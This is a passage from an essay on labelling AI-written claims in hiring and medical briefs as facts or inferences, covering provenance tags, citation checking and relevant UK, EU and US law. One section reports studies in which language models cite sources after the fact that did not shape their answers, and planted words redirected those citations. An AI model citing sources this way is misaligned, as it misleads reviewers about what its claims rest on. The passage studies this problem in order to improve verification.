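Finally, Bennett can contest the conviction and the prediction on different grounds. She can prove today that the conviction isn't hers, using her birth certificate or fingerprints, and if the hospital records the correction, it should hold for every later brief. She can challenge the data or the comparison group behind the prediction, but she can't prove that she will stay. Even if the 90 percent is exactly right, she can also object to losing a job because of what other people did, an objection that wouldn't apply to a conviction that really was hers.

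### Would a complete probability model help?

A defender of probabilities can reply that this is a criticism of a bad summary, not of probability itself. A complete model would have separate variables for whether the file is Bennett's, whether a clerk mistyped the date, why she took time off and whether she will leave. It would also specify how new evidence changes each probability. The two claims would then look quite different, even though both are currently at 90 percent.

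This reply is correct, and it answers much of the argument about evidence. A complete model could even calculate whether calling the court or talking with Bennett would be the better use of the manager's hour. But the difference between the two lies in the structure of the model, which the manager sees only if the brief includes some of it. The sentence "The file may belong to someone else" puts a variable in the model into words and also labels the kind of support. The reply therefore supports using probability, but not giving the manager a percentage alone.

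*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) proposes a method in which a language model compares a patient's information with the typical symptoms of a possible disease and sorts the evidence into supporting, missing and contradicting items. It then weights the items and merges them into one score. A doctor who sees only the score can't tell whether it is middling because the patient hasn't had a blood test yet or because the test pointed to another disease. The items would show this, so the software should display them alongside the score.

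Nobody has a complete model of Bennett. It would need error rates for courts, clerks and former managers, and the number a language model outputs when prompted for its confidence doesn't come from any such calculation that the vendor can inspect. A complete model also wouldn't settle whether Bennett may fairly lose the job because of other people's behaviour. A defender of probabilities may call this a question about values rather than evidence, and I think that is fair, but the manager still has to answer it and needs to know which claims raise it.

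### Which statement the number is about

Even an accurate percentage can apply to a different statement from the one beside it. The software can assign 99 percent confidence to its reading that Bennett's CV lists Harlow Pharmacy from 2019 to 2023, because dates on a CV are easy to read. That percentage doesn't measure whether she worked there in those years.

Suppose the software extracts 100 job dates from CVs, each with a confidence of 99 percent, and 85 percent of the job dates on CVs are accurate. About 99 of the extracted dates will match the CVs, but only about 84 will be both correctly copied and true. A vendor that checks the output against the CVs will conclude that the 99 percent figure is well calibrated, while one that checks it against former employers' payroll files will find the figure about 15 points too high. Both tests can be sound, but only the payroll test supports printing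 any confidence figure after "She worked at Harlow Pharmacy from 2019 to 2023".

Predictions have the same problem when the recorded outcome differs from what the reader cares about. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its scores appeared well calibrated for costs among both Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, so the algorithm understated their needs.

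Past decisions can distort the outcome too. If a hospital gave better shifts to employees it expected to lose, and many of them stayed, its files would make similar applicants seem likely to stay even without the better shifts. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models allow for this when they write prediction software. Without guidance, the newer models did so in 78 percent of their answers about employment but only 2 percent about healthcare. With explicit instructions about what to predict and how, the models got it right 99 to 100 percent of the time.

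The brief can avoid the confusion about Bennett's job dates by applying the 99 percent only to the statement that her CV lists them, and adding that nobody has called Harlow. If the manager then calls and the pharmacy confirms the dates, the claim about when Bennett worked there becomes much more certain, but the confidence that the software read her CV correctly doesn't change.

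## Tracing each claim to its source

The manager can see that Bennett's job dates come from her CV only if the software kept a record of where it found them. A provenance tag stores that information, and producing one takes five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Find the passage or computation behind each claim.
3. Check that the passage or computation supports the claim.
4. Attach the source, its date and the method.
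5. Keep the tag with the claim when someone copies or shortens the text.

Splitting a text into separate claims can itself introduce errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks hospital summaries against the patient's chart. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they had shown no evidence of several conditions, including an infection around the eyes. The program turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no evidence of the eye infection, which a heart ultrasound can't detect. But when sentences are left whole, more of them are impossible to check. In summaries written by doctors, almost 20 percent of the sentences made no checkable statement, mostly because they were incomplete or vague, compared with 0.4 percent of the claims the program had split out.

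### Two sentences from the brief

AI advice about a job applicant might include the sentences "She has a 14-month employment gap" and "She left her last job after a conflict". The first makes one claim, which the software confirms by finding the two CV entries behind it and repeating the subtraction.

The other sentence makes two claims, that Bennett left her last job and that a conflict came before it. Her CV gives an end date for the job, which supports the claim that she left. A search of the whole file finds nothing about a conflict. The software can now fill in the tags:

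| Part of the tag | Employment gap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The CV dates leave a 14-month gap | Bennett had a conflict at her last job |
| Source | Two entries on the CV | None found |
| Maker and date | Bennett, on the day she applied | None |
| Method | Subtraction by the CV program | Wording by the language model |
| Result of the check | Supported | Not addressed anywhere in the file |
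| Still unchecked | The dates, and any jobs left off the CV | The whole claim |

"Not addressed" is more useful here than a plain "no". *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a similar billing checker. For each item on a bill, its model must choose one code to show whether the patient's file supports the item, contradicts it or lacks a detail that the billing rule requires. A reference saying that Bennett got on well with everyone until her last day would contradict the claim of conflict, but if her file has nothing about how she got on with people, the claim is only unsupported. In both cases, the software should delete the claim of conflict and keep "She left her last job".

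The statement about the gap can stay, reworded as "The dates on her CV leave a 14-month gap". Its tag lists the two entries, so the software can recalculate the gap if Bennett corrects a date.

Existing standards cover much of this. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for provenance, links things (such as the CV and the figure of 14 months) to activities (such as the subtraction) and to the people or programs responsible. FHIR, the health-record format with the verification codes, also has a Provenance entry showing who made or changed a record, when, and from what source.

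These standards record where a claim came from, not whether it is true. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of Archbishop Ussher's claim that the Earth was created in 4004 BC, which is false even though it is correctly attributed to him. They also object that a neutral "according to X" hides whether X proved something, believed it or only supposed it, so a brief also needs a field for the kind of claim. For each piece of evidence, Al Ameen's analysis software stores whom the statement is about and whether the text asserts it, denies it, or presents it as a plan or a hypothesis. With such a field, "Bennett hopes to retrain as a teacher" is less likely to become "Bennett is retraining as a teacher".

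### Who writes the tag

When a program looks up Bennett's licence, it can also write the tag, including the address it queried, the licence number, the time and the reply. This tag is a log of what the program did, so it should be right unless the program has a bug or someone alters the log. Alternatively, the vendor can ask the language model to name a source after each sentence it writes. That is easier to build and also works for letters and other free text. But the model generates these citations too, and it can produce a plausible one for a sentence that it got from somewhere else.

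*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from its training and then cites a document for that answer. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can give that answer and then cite any document that mentions Berlin, even one about its nightlife. If the cited document happens to name the capital, the citation is correct, but a reader can't tell that the document didn't influence the answer.

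In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily they could change which source a model cites. They gave a small model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

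In three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the planted words attracted the citation for 9 to 15 percent of claims. In a fourth set, based on web pages, they did so for 3 percent. Three search agents that developers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported rates of up to 57 percent for a larger model, but they did not run a comparison in which nothing was planted. Khan and Bhuyan show why that comparison matters. In one version of their test, models cited the altered passage 79 to 90 percent of the time, which would look very bad on its own, but they had cited the same passage every time before it was altered.

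The experiment doesn't quite prove that the model added the original citations afterwards to justify its answers. The planted words do state part of the answer, so a careless reader might honestly take the cartoon summary as support. The model is also small and dated. But citing afterwards and reading carelessly would both be worrying in a hiring file, where nearly every page contains Bennett's name and her employers' names and a model could easily cite the wrong one.

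How the model arrived at a sentence matters when a source changes. If Harlow withdraws a letter, the hospital has to find every claim that depended on it, and a citation chosen after the claim was written may point to a different document. When no source has changed, a manager may reasonably not care how the model arrived at a sentence, provided the cited page supports it.

Even when software writes the tags, the model still decides where to put them. The register program can number its reply as item 1, but the model chooses which sentence to mark "item 1". The vendor can avoid this by having ordinary code insert finished sentences for the licence and the employment gap, though the text will be stiffer. This won't work for a reference letter, because something has to read the letter and work out who is speaking and how they know. Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025), in *FACTAPPEAL*, trained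 models to do this for news sentences, marking which claims relied on a source and whether the source was, for example, a witness, an official or an expert. The best of these small models reached an average F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean no missed and no false marks. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have to guess, unlike the register program.

### A genuine quotation and an unsupported conclusion

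The vendor could require an exact quotation for every claim, since ordinary code can check whether the quoted words appear in the source, but passing that check doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Depending on the model, 1 to 30 percent of the cited answers in Al Ameen's test on invented firms contained a quotation that wasn't verbatim, and answers with only verbatim quotations were right just 49 to 73 percent of the time.

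A correct answer with a genuine quotation can still be a lucky guess. In a blind audit, judges without access to the answer key assessed whether the cited records established each answer. Al Ameen then counted how often they did so for the answers that were correct and had verbatim quotations:

| Model | Original records | With added articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30% | 74% |
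| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 27% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 48% |

In one case, the evidence for "no funding round is being prepared" was a sentence about last year's accounts. Most firms are not preparing a funding round, so "no" is usually right, but the quotation only makes the answer look researched. The same mistake could favor Bennett if a brief quoted her tidy employment history as evidence that she has no convictions.

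The second column shows the results after Al Ameen added articles that plainly stated many of the answers. The models' citations improved greatly, so part of the problem was that the records couldn't answer some of the questions. A hiring template with a compulsory "reason for leaving" field creates the same problem when the records don't give a reason.

Even when the source contains the answer, models often quote too little of it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and to give a verbatim quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a quotation to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78 percent.

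In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy from the twelfth week, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Less often, a model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did or applied it to more patients. In Bennett's file, "Laura worked with us until March 2023" would be a genuine quotation but poor support for the claim "Harlow dismissed her in March 2023".

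Claims that the quotation didn't support usually had support elsewhere in the guideline. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37 to 85 percent. This second search helps anyone who wants to check a claim. But it is designed to choose citations after the claim has been made, so they can't show which document the claim originally depended on.

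*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates the questions of whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Matching the quoted words shows only that the passage exists. The court file in Bennett's brief isn't adequate for rejecting her while it is unclear whether the file is about her.

### Checking a text against the file

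Since models can't be relied on to cite their sources correctly, researchers have built separate programs to check the finished text. One is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues present in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). They used it to check seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, which contained about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources failed to fully support 50 to 90 percent of the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements and nearly half of the answers lacked full support. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reported that GPT-4 agreed with doctors' judgments of sources 88 percent of the time.

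These models are now old, though the guideline experiment suggests that newer ones still have the problem. If 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements had failed independently, only 12 percent of six-statement answers would have been fully supported, but slightly more than half of all its answers were. Unless most of the answers were very short, the failures must have clustered in some of them. A manager who finds one unsupported sentence in a brief therefore has good reason to check the rest.

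SourceCheckup checks general medical statements, whereas VeriFact checks statements about particular patients. VeriFact splits a patient's summary and chart into short statements. For each claim in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 relevant statements from the chart, and a language model decides whether they support the claim, fail to support it or don't address it. According to one summary, a patient needed a breathing tube "due to worsening septic shock". The nursing notes showed that staff had inserted it for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the claim as not supported. The summary gave an invented reason for a real event, the same type of error as in Bennett's conflict.

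To test the program, Chung and colleagues had three clinicians judge each of 13,290 statements about 100 intensive-care patients. On summaries written by a model, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7 percent of whole sentences and 88.8 percent of single claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7 percent of sentences and 88.5 percent of claims. This comparison somewhat favors the program, because a majority verdict is more consistent than another individual's opinion. Most of the statements were supported, so a program that approved everything would also have scored well.

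Among statements that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, agreement between clinicians was only about a third. Agreement was bound to be low in this group because it includes many of the disagreements, but these are also the statements on which a hospital most needs a reliable verdict.

Agreement was lower, about 79 percent, on summaries written by doctors, even when the researchers merged the two negative verdicts. The doctors had talked with patients and read notes that the program didn't have. A recruiting system would have the same problem with anything Bennett mentioned in her interview, so when a sentence is marked "not addressed," someone should add the missing source rather than let the system delete the sentence automatically. Deleting the conflict claim is right because its tag shows that the model wrote it and no person has come forward as its source.

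VeriFact also treats everything in the chart as true. If a doctor corrects an error in a new note, the old note remains, and VeriFact can still retrieve it as support. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms and family history from the notes of people with colorectal cancer, addresses part of this problem. When it finds a symptom mentioned, it checks whether the note affirms that the patient has it now. It accepts a statement that a symptom is absent only if a search finds no text affirming the symptom. Recruiting software could use the same rule before it reports "no convictions found".

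The checking program should receive the text around a quotation as well as the quotation itself. *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared full passages with short extracts as evidence for general-knowledge claims. With three possible verdicts, the best of four small classifiers was right 48 percent of the time with full passages and 39 percent with extracts. Both results are too poor for practical use, but it makes sense that full passages did better. "Bennett was often late" means something else if the next sentence in the letter is "because we kept changing her shifts without telling her". The manager can still get the short quotation, with a link to the whole passage.

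### When the text moves on

A manager who copies a sentence from the brief into an email usually leaves out the tag, so the email may no longer show where the claim came from. Summarising can also remove qualifiers, as when condensed notes present a rumour as fact.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with the records of 300 hospital stays. They had one model add an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to an existing clinical note, and had other models summarise the stay. The added diagnosis reappeared in 25 percent of the main model's summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16 percent when it was unrelated. When it reappeared, it was nearly always still worded as a possibility, and at most 0.6 percent of the summaries presented it as confirmed.

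The models did well in that respect. But a doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" in a summary will assume that a colleague examined the patient and suspected it, when in fact a program added the words to the colleague's note. Ordinary measures of summary quality did not detect the additions. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and considered 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five were likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is small and the researchers planted the errors, so the figures can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

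The same researchers also inserted whole AI summaries into the records. When these made up half of a record, the next summary was rated about 0.5 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when the inserted text was snippets copied from earlier notes. There was no measurable loss when a model only reworded the copied notes. A tag that marks text as AI-written should therefore also record whether the model reworded its source or condensed it.

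Copies can make a weak claim look well supported. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Bennett had a conflict at her last job, and that a note reporting one is four times as likely to exist if she did. One such note raises the probability to 31 percent. Three independent notes raise it to 88 percent, but if two are copies of the first, the probability is still 31 percent. Software that finds three matching passages without detecting their common origin will count one rumour as three independent reports.

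### Keeping the tags, and the price

Al Ameen's software groups republished copies of an announcement and counts them as one source. Recruiting software can do the same if every copied claim keeps a pointer to its original source. The pointer also prevents the brief's own guesses from being treated as evidence later. If the manager saves "left after a conflict" in the hospital's file, the next search will trace the claim to the old brief, find no source there, and not count it as evidence.

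Shortening is harder because it changes the wording and merges claims. The safest method is to write each new summary from the stored claims and their tags, never from an earlier summary. The software can then split the new text into claims and compare each one with the stored claims. In the shortened version of Bennett's brief, this should catch the stray "again" in "likely to leave again within a year". The comparison adds model calls to every brief, and the comparing model will sometimes miss a change.

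Strict tracing also leaves a lot out. Al Ameen's software computes its best-supported answers directly from recorded evidence and can repeat the computation on request. These answers were correct in 42 of the 45 cases the scoring could settle (93 percent), but they covered only 2.6 percent of the questions. When another model restated 233 facts in unfamiliar wording, the software recovered 16 percent of them. It made no errors, but a manager would soon stop using a recruiting tool that missed five out of six facts.

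A claim can be traced perfectly to its source and still be false. The software gave a firm's headcount as 400, based on a sentence about salary letters going out to "around 400 of the team". The firm had 450 employees. The quotation was genuine and the computation repeatable, but the figure covered only the staff receiving letters. The trace did make the faulty rule easy to find, and the same rule had caused other errors.

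People could check every claim instead, but that takes time. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on their judgements, about two and a half minutes each. At that rate, one person would need about 49 hours to check six claims for each of 200 applicants. Checking a job application would take less time because it is much shorter than an intensive-care chart, but few hospitals would pay for even half those hours. Hospitals could leave the licence and the arithmetic to software that writes its own tags, and have a person check only claims that could get an applicant rejected, such as the conviction in Bennett's brief.

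## Legal duties to mark inferences as inferences

A vendor that keeps a tag with every claim already does much of what the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, asks for. The ICO's guidance on AI and accuracy covers outputs such as Bennett's predicted departure. An organisation should mark these as "statistically informed guesses" and record where the data came from and which AI system produced the inference. If the data turn out to be wrong or the system flawed, it should record that too. A person whom a wrong inference could affect may ask for a note in the file that contradicts it.

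The guidance is based on a legal duty to keep personal data accurate, which UK law defines as not "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The hospital's record that Bennett will leave within a year is wrong if she stays, but a record that a model gave her a score of 0.71 in March remains accurate however long she works there. Labelling the prediction as a model's output therefore protects the hospital as well as Bennett, which raises the question of how much it helps her.

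The accuracy duty is law, but the AI guidance says only that organisations "should" mark guesses. The ICO's *Principles*, its guidance for police, explains that "should" refers to what the regulator expects organisations to do to comply, not to a requirement in legislation. An organisation may take a different approach if it can show that this also complies. The AI guidance probably uses "should" in the same way.

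The ICO has been reviewing its AI guidance since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the old wording remains in place for now. In mid-2026, ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, did not include a new version. The regulator is also working on a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

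### Facts and assessments in police files

European police forces have a firmer rule. Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, requires member states to make forces distinguish, as far as possible, "personal data based on facts" from data "based on personal assessments". Before a force sends data to another authority, it must check their quality as far as practicable and add what the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and current the data are. If the data turn out to be incorrect, the force must tell the recipient without delay. The UK has kept the distinction in its own statute, in a section headed *The fourth data protection principle* (2018).

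German law goes further. Section 73 of the Federal Data Protection Act directs authorities to mark assessments as such where possible and appropriate. It must also be possible to establish which body holds the documents behind an assessment. Several German states have the same requirement in their own laws. If an officer in Kassel enters that a man is likely to become violent, a colleague in another city who reads the entry can find out which station has the underlying reports and call to check whether they support the assessment.

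These laws are less clear about a machine's score. The Directive doesn't define "personal assessment", which ordinarily suggests a judgement made by a person. When software calculates that a man has a high risk of reoffending, no officer has made that judgement. But the Directive's only other category is facts, and a police force could argue that the score is "based on facts" because the software calculated it from arrest records. The recipient would then get a prediction under the same heading as a fingerprint, which is surely what the rule is meant to prevent.

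It makes more sense to split the entry into a fact, that the software returned "high risk" on a certain day, and an assessment, that the man will reoffend. The Directive's preamble takes a similar approach to witness statements, which are often impossible to verify, by applying the accuracy requirement to the fact that someone made the statement, not to its content. The ICO's police guidance also makes the question easier by referring to "a matter of opinion or assessments", without the word "personal". However, Leiser and Custers discuss facts and opinions as one of three conceptual problems with the Directive in *The Law Enforcement Directive*.

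Evidence on whether police follow the rule is mostly indirect. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, 2026), written for the network European Digital Rights, covers Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia. Most of the research was done in 2023 and 2024, and Article 7 was not among its four topics. But it found that all five countries restrict people's rights over their police data more broadly than the Directive allows, in some cases by excluding whole categories of data. Someone who can't see a police file can't find out whether it presents an officer's suspicion as fact. The network campaigns against police surveillance, so an official assessment would be a useful check. The European Commission had to deliver its own evaluation by 6 May 2026, according to SCL's *EDPB contributes to the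 LED evaluation and adopts recommendations* (2026).

Correct wording may not be enough to protect the person described. West Fargo police described the face match for Angela Lipps only as a resemblance, which would probably satisfy Article 7, but she still went to jail.

### American rights to see and dispute a report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the American law under which Sergio Ramirez sued TransUnion, relies less on wording than on letting people see and correct what others read about them. A company that compiles reports on consumers must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an item, the company must investigate for free, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything inaccurate or unverifiable. An employer that wants a report on an applicant must say so in a separate document and get the applicant's permission. It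 must also give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of the report.

These rights work well for correcting the conviction in Bennett's brief. She would see it before the hospital rejected her and could point out that the date of birth isn't hers, and the company would have to remove it. They would help her much less with the prediction, because an investigator could confirm that the software had read her CV correctly and returned 0.71, and might then close the dispute without addressing her complaint that she has no plans to leave.

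A case against the credit bureau Equifax shows how courts may apply the Fair Credit Reporting Act's accuracy duty to scores. In 2022 a coding error caused Equifax to miscalculate many people's credit scores. The company argued that it had reasonably read the duty as not covering scores at all. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge let the claim under the Act go ahead, noting that the rulings Equifax relied on concerned scores that were reported correctly but allegedly misleading. If other judges draw the same line, a person could sue over a miscalculated score but perhaps not over a correctly calculated one that gives a wrong impression of her. The Act's general right to see one's file also doesn't extend to "risk scores or predictors", though separate rules give people access to credit scores.

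*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* will test whether hiring scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed the case in a California county court on 20 January 2026, and Eightfold moved it to federal court on 2 March, according to the training company AI CERTs. The plaintiffs argue that the "Match Score" Eightfold gives each applicant is a consumer report, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). The Act defines that term broadly, including information about someone's "character" or "personal characteristics" that a consumer reporting agency passes on for use in employment decisions. The complaint alleges that Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*. The plaintiffs also say that applicants never received the notice and copy of the report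 that the Act requires before a rejection.

On this theory, inference strengthens the case for regulation. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) points out that software that only organises job titles and dates is harder to bring under the Act than software that rates a person's qualities. A vendor couldn't avoid the Act by labelling "introvert" as a guess, because the definition covers guesses about character. If an applicant disputed "introvert" and nobody could verify it, the Act, read literally, would require the company to delete it. A court may well hesitate to read it that way, since people could then have almost any unflattering inference deleted by objecting to it.

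If Eightfold only analyses what applicants provide, as it argues, it is more like a supplier of office software than a credit bureau. A law firm's analysis, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, mentions two ways to support this defence. The Act exempts information solely about dealings between the consumer and whoever makes the report. The court might also find that a vendor like Eightfold doesn't assemble or evaluate information for the purposes that define a consumer reporting agency. Both arguments look much weaker if the plaintiffs can prove the scraping, because a profile built from other websites is hard to describe as something the applicant submitted. The outcome may therefore depend more on where the data came from than on what kind of claim a score is.

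In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular that supported the plaintiffs. It stated that the Act often governs background reports and scores that employers buy from third parties (Cooley, *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users*, 2024). The Bureau withdrew this interpretation in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the statute did not change. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the question as undecided on 1 October 2026.

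### When a score becomes a decision

EU courts have settled that inferences about people are personal data, at least in many situations. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are personal data about the candidate, so opinions count as well as facts. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation and so falls under the strict rules for sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that those rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a vendor whose software wrongly infers that Bennett is Muslim can't use the error as a defence.

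*SCHUFA*, from December 2023, is the most important ruling on scores. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only advised lenders, who made the decisions themselves. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny making any decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

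In February 2025 the Court explained what a person can then ask for. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For Bennett, that would mean learning what her score would have been without the 14-month gap, which is more useful to her than the label "inference".

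British law also depends on whether a person really makes the decision. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that wholly automated significant decisions were generally banned until 5 February 2026, when new rules permitted them subject to safeguards. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. These duties apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so an employer can avoid them by having a manager consider each application properly.

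In March 2026, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reported on talks with more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making some decisions alone. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager whose software marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications carefully, opens some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager has made the decisions on the green applicants, but the red applicants' rejections are automated decisions that the manager merely clicked through.

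The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit, so nobody can calculate from its findings how common the practice is. Employers that agree to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely.

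Labelling an inference in a brief doesn't help an applicant whose brief nobody opens. If the hospital sorts applicants by score and the manager never reaches Bennett's name, the manager won't read the sentence "47 percent of flagged applicants leave." The ICO says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or provide the safeguards. Its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), tells organisations to weigh the risk of error before they use the results of profiling. The regulator planned to publish the final version in winter 2026.

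Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometrics, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Recruitment software that profiles applicants always counts as high-risk.

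These duties do not apply yet. Those for recruitment, credit and policing were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even when the duties apply, Article 14 will not require a mark on each inferred sentence. A vendor could probably comply with good training material and a clear screen, while still printing an inference such as "likely to leave" in the same type as a fact such as the licence.

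### Whether a marked guess may be used

Even if the hospital complies with everything, and its brief states that a model flagged Bennett, names the comparison group and gives the right percentage, the manager may still reject her because of the brief. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt identified this problem in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European data-protection law gives people a fair amount of control over the data they hand over, but little over what others conclude from it. For example, it is much easier for a person to correct a wrong date on a CV than to object to a conclusion that someone drew from the right date.

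"A Right to Reasonable Inferences", a 2019 paper by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes a new right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable.

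For Bennett, the vendor could answer the point about reliability with its table of flagged applicants and departures. It would have more trouble explaining why fourteen months without a job should count against someone who may have spent them nursing her father. The current marking rules do not require it to explain this.

A defender of existing law can point to other protections. The ICO's guidance already treats insufficient statistical accuracy as a possible breach of the fairness principle, and personal data must be relevant to their purpose. *SCHUFA* and the Austrian ruling came after Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote. Discrimination law can also apply to a score directly, however it is labelled. Mills reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, which alleges that Workday's screening software disadvantages applicants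 by race, age and disability. These protections are real but limited. The European and British rules on automated decisions stop applying when a manager gives the score real thought, and discrimination law protects only certain groups. People with career gaps aren't one of them, although women might be able to show that a penalty for gaps falls mainly on them.

A harder objection is that someone must decide which inferences are acceptable. Employers, applicants and regulators will disagree about career gaps, for example, and a regulator can't debate every input to every model. But legislators have set such limits before. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. At the time of *SCHUFA*, German law required credit scores to come from a scientifically recognised statistical method and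 not to rest on a person's address alone, though the Court doubted that Germany had the power to make this rule. Lists of forbidden or suspect inputs are cruder than a general right, but a vendor can follow them without guessing what a judge will find reasonable.

Companies also object that justifying an inference could expose trade secrets or help applicants game the score. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognised that trade secret protection would be an obstacle. The Austrian ruling suggests a compromise in which the company cannot refuse outright but must show the disputed material to a regulator or judge, who weighs the interests.

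A strict rule for software might push employers back to hunches that leave no record, because a manager who privately thinks people with employment gaps are unreliable doesn't have to justify that method to anyone. That is a good reason to apply the same standard to managers' written reasons, but a weaker one for exempting the software, because a vendor can test its model on thousands of cases before selling it and a manager can't test a hunch that way.

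A right to challenge unreasonable inferences would still depend on the marking rules. If the brief states only that Bennett is unreliable, she will try to prove that she isn't, perhaps with references from Harlow Pharmacy. She can object to the use of her career gap only if someone tells her that the statement came from a model and that the gap lowered her score.

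## Designing the label

A hiring manager may have two hundred briefs to read, so an epistemic label has to fit beside its sentence and make sense at a glance. The vendor can mark each sentence as fact or inference, grade them all on one scale, give separate marks for kind and strength of support, or rely on wording such as "according to her CV". Here is how the first three formats might treat Bennett's six sentences, if the vendor prints "low" for anything less likely than not:

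| Sentence | Fact or inference | One scale | Kind and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active licence | Fact | High | Verified record, high |
| Harlow, 2019 to 2023 | Fact | Medium | Reported claim, medium |
| Conviction | Fact | Low | Record with unresolved identity, low |
| 14-month gap | Fact | Medium | Derived claim, medium |
| Likely to leave | Inference | Low | Statistical inference, low |
| Left after a conflict | Inference | Low | Unsupported claim, none |

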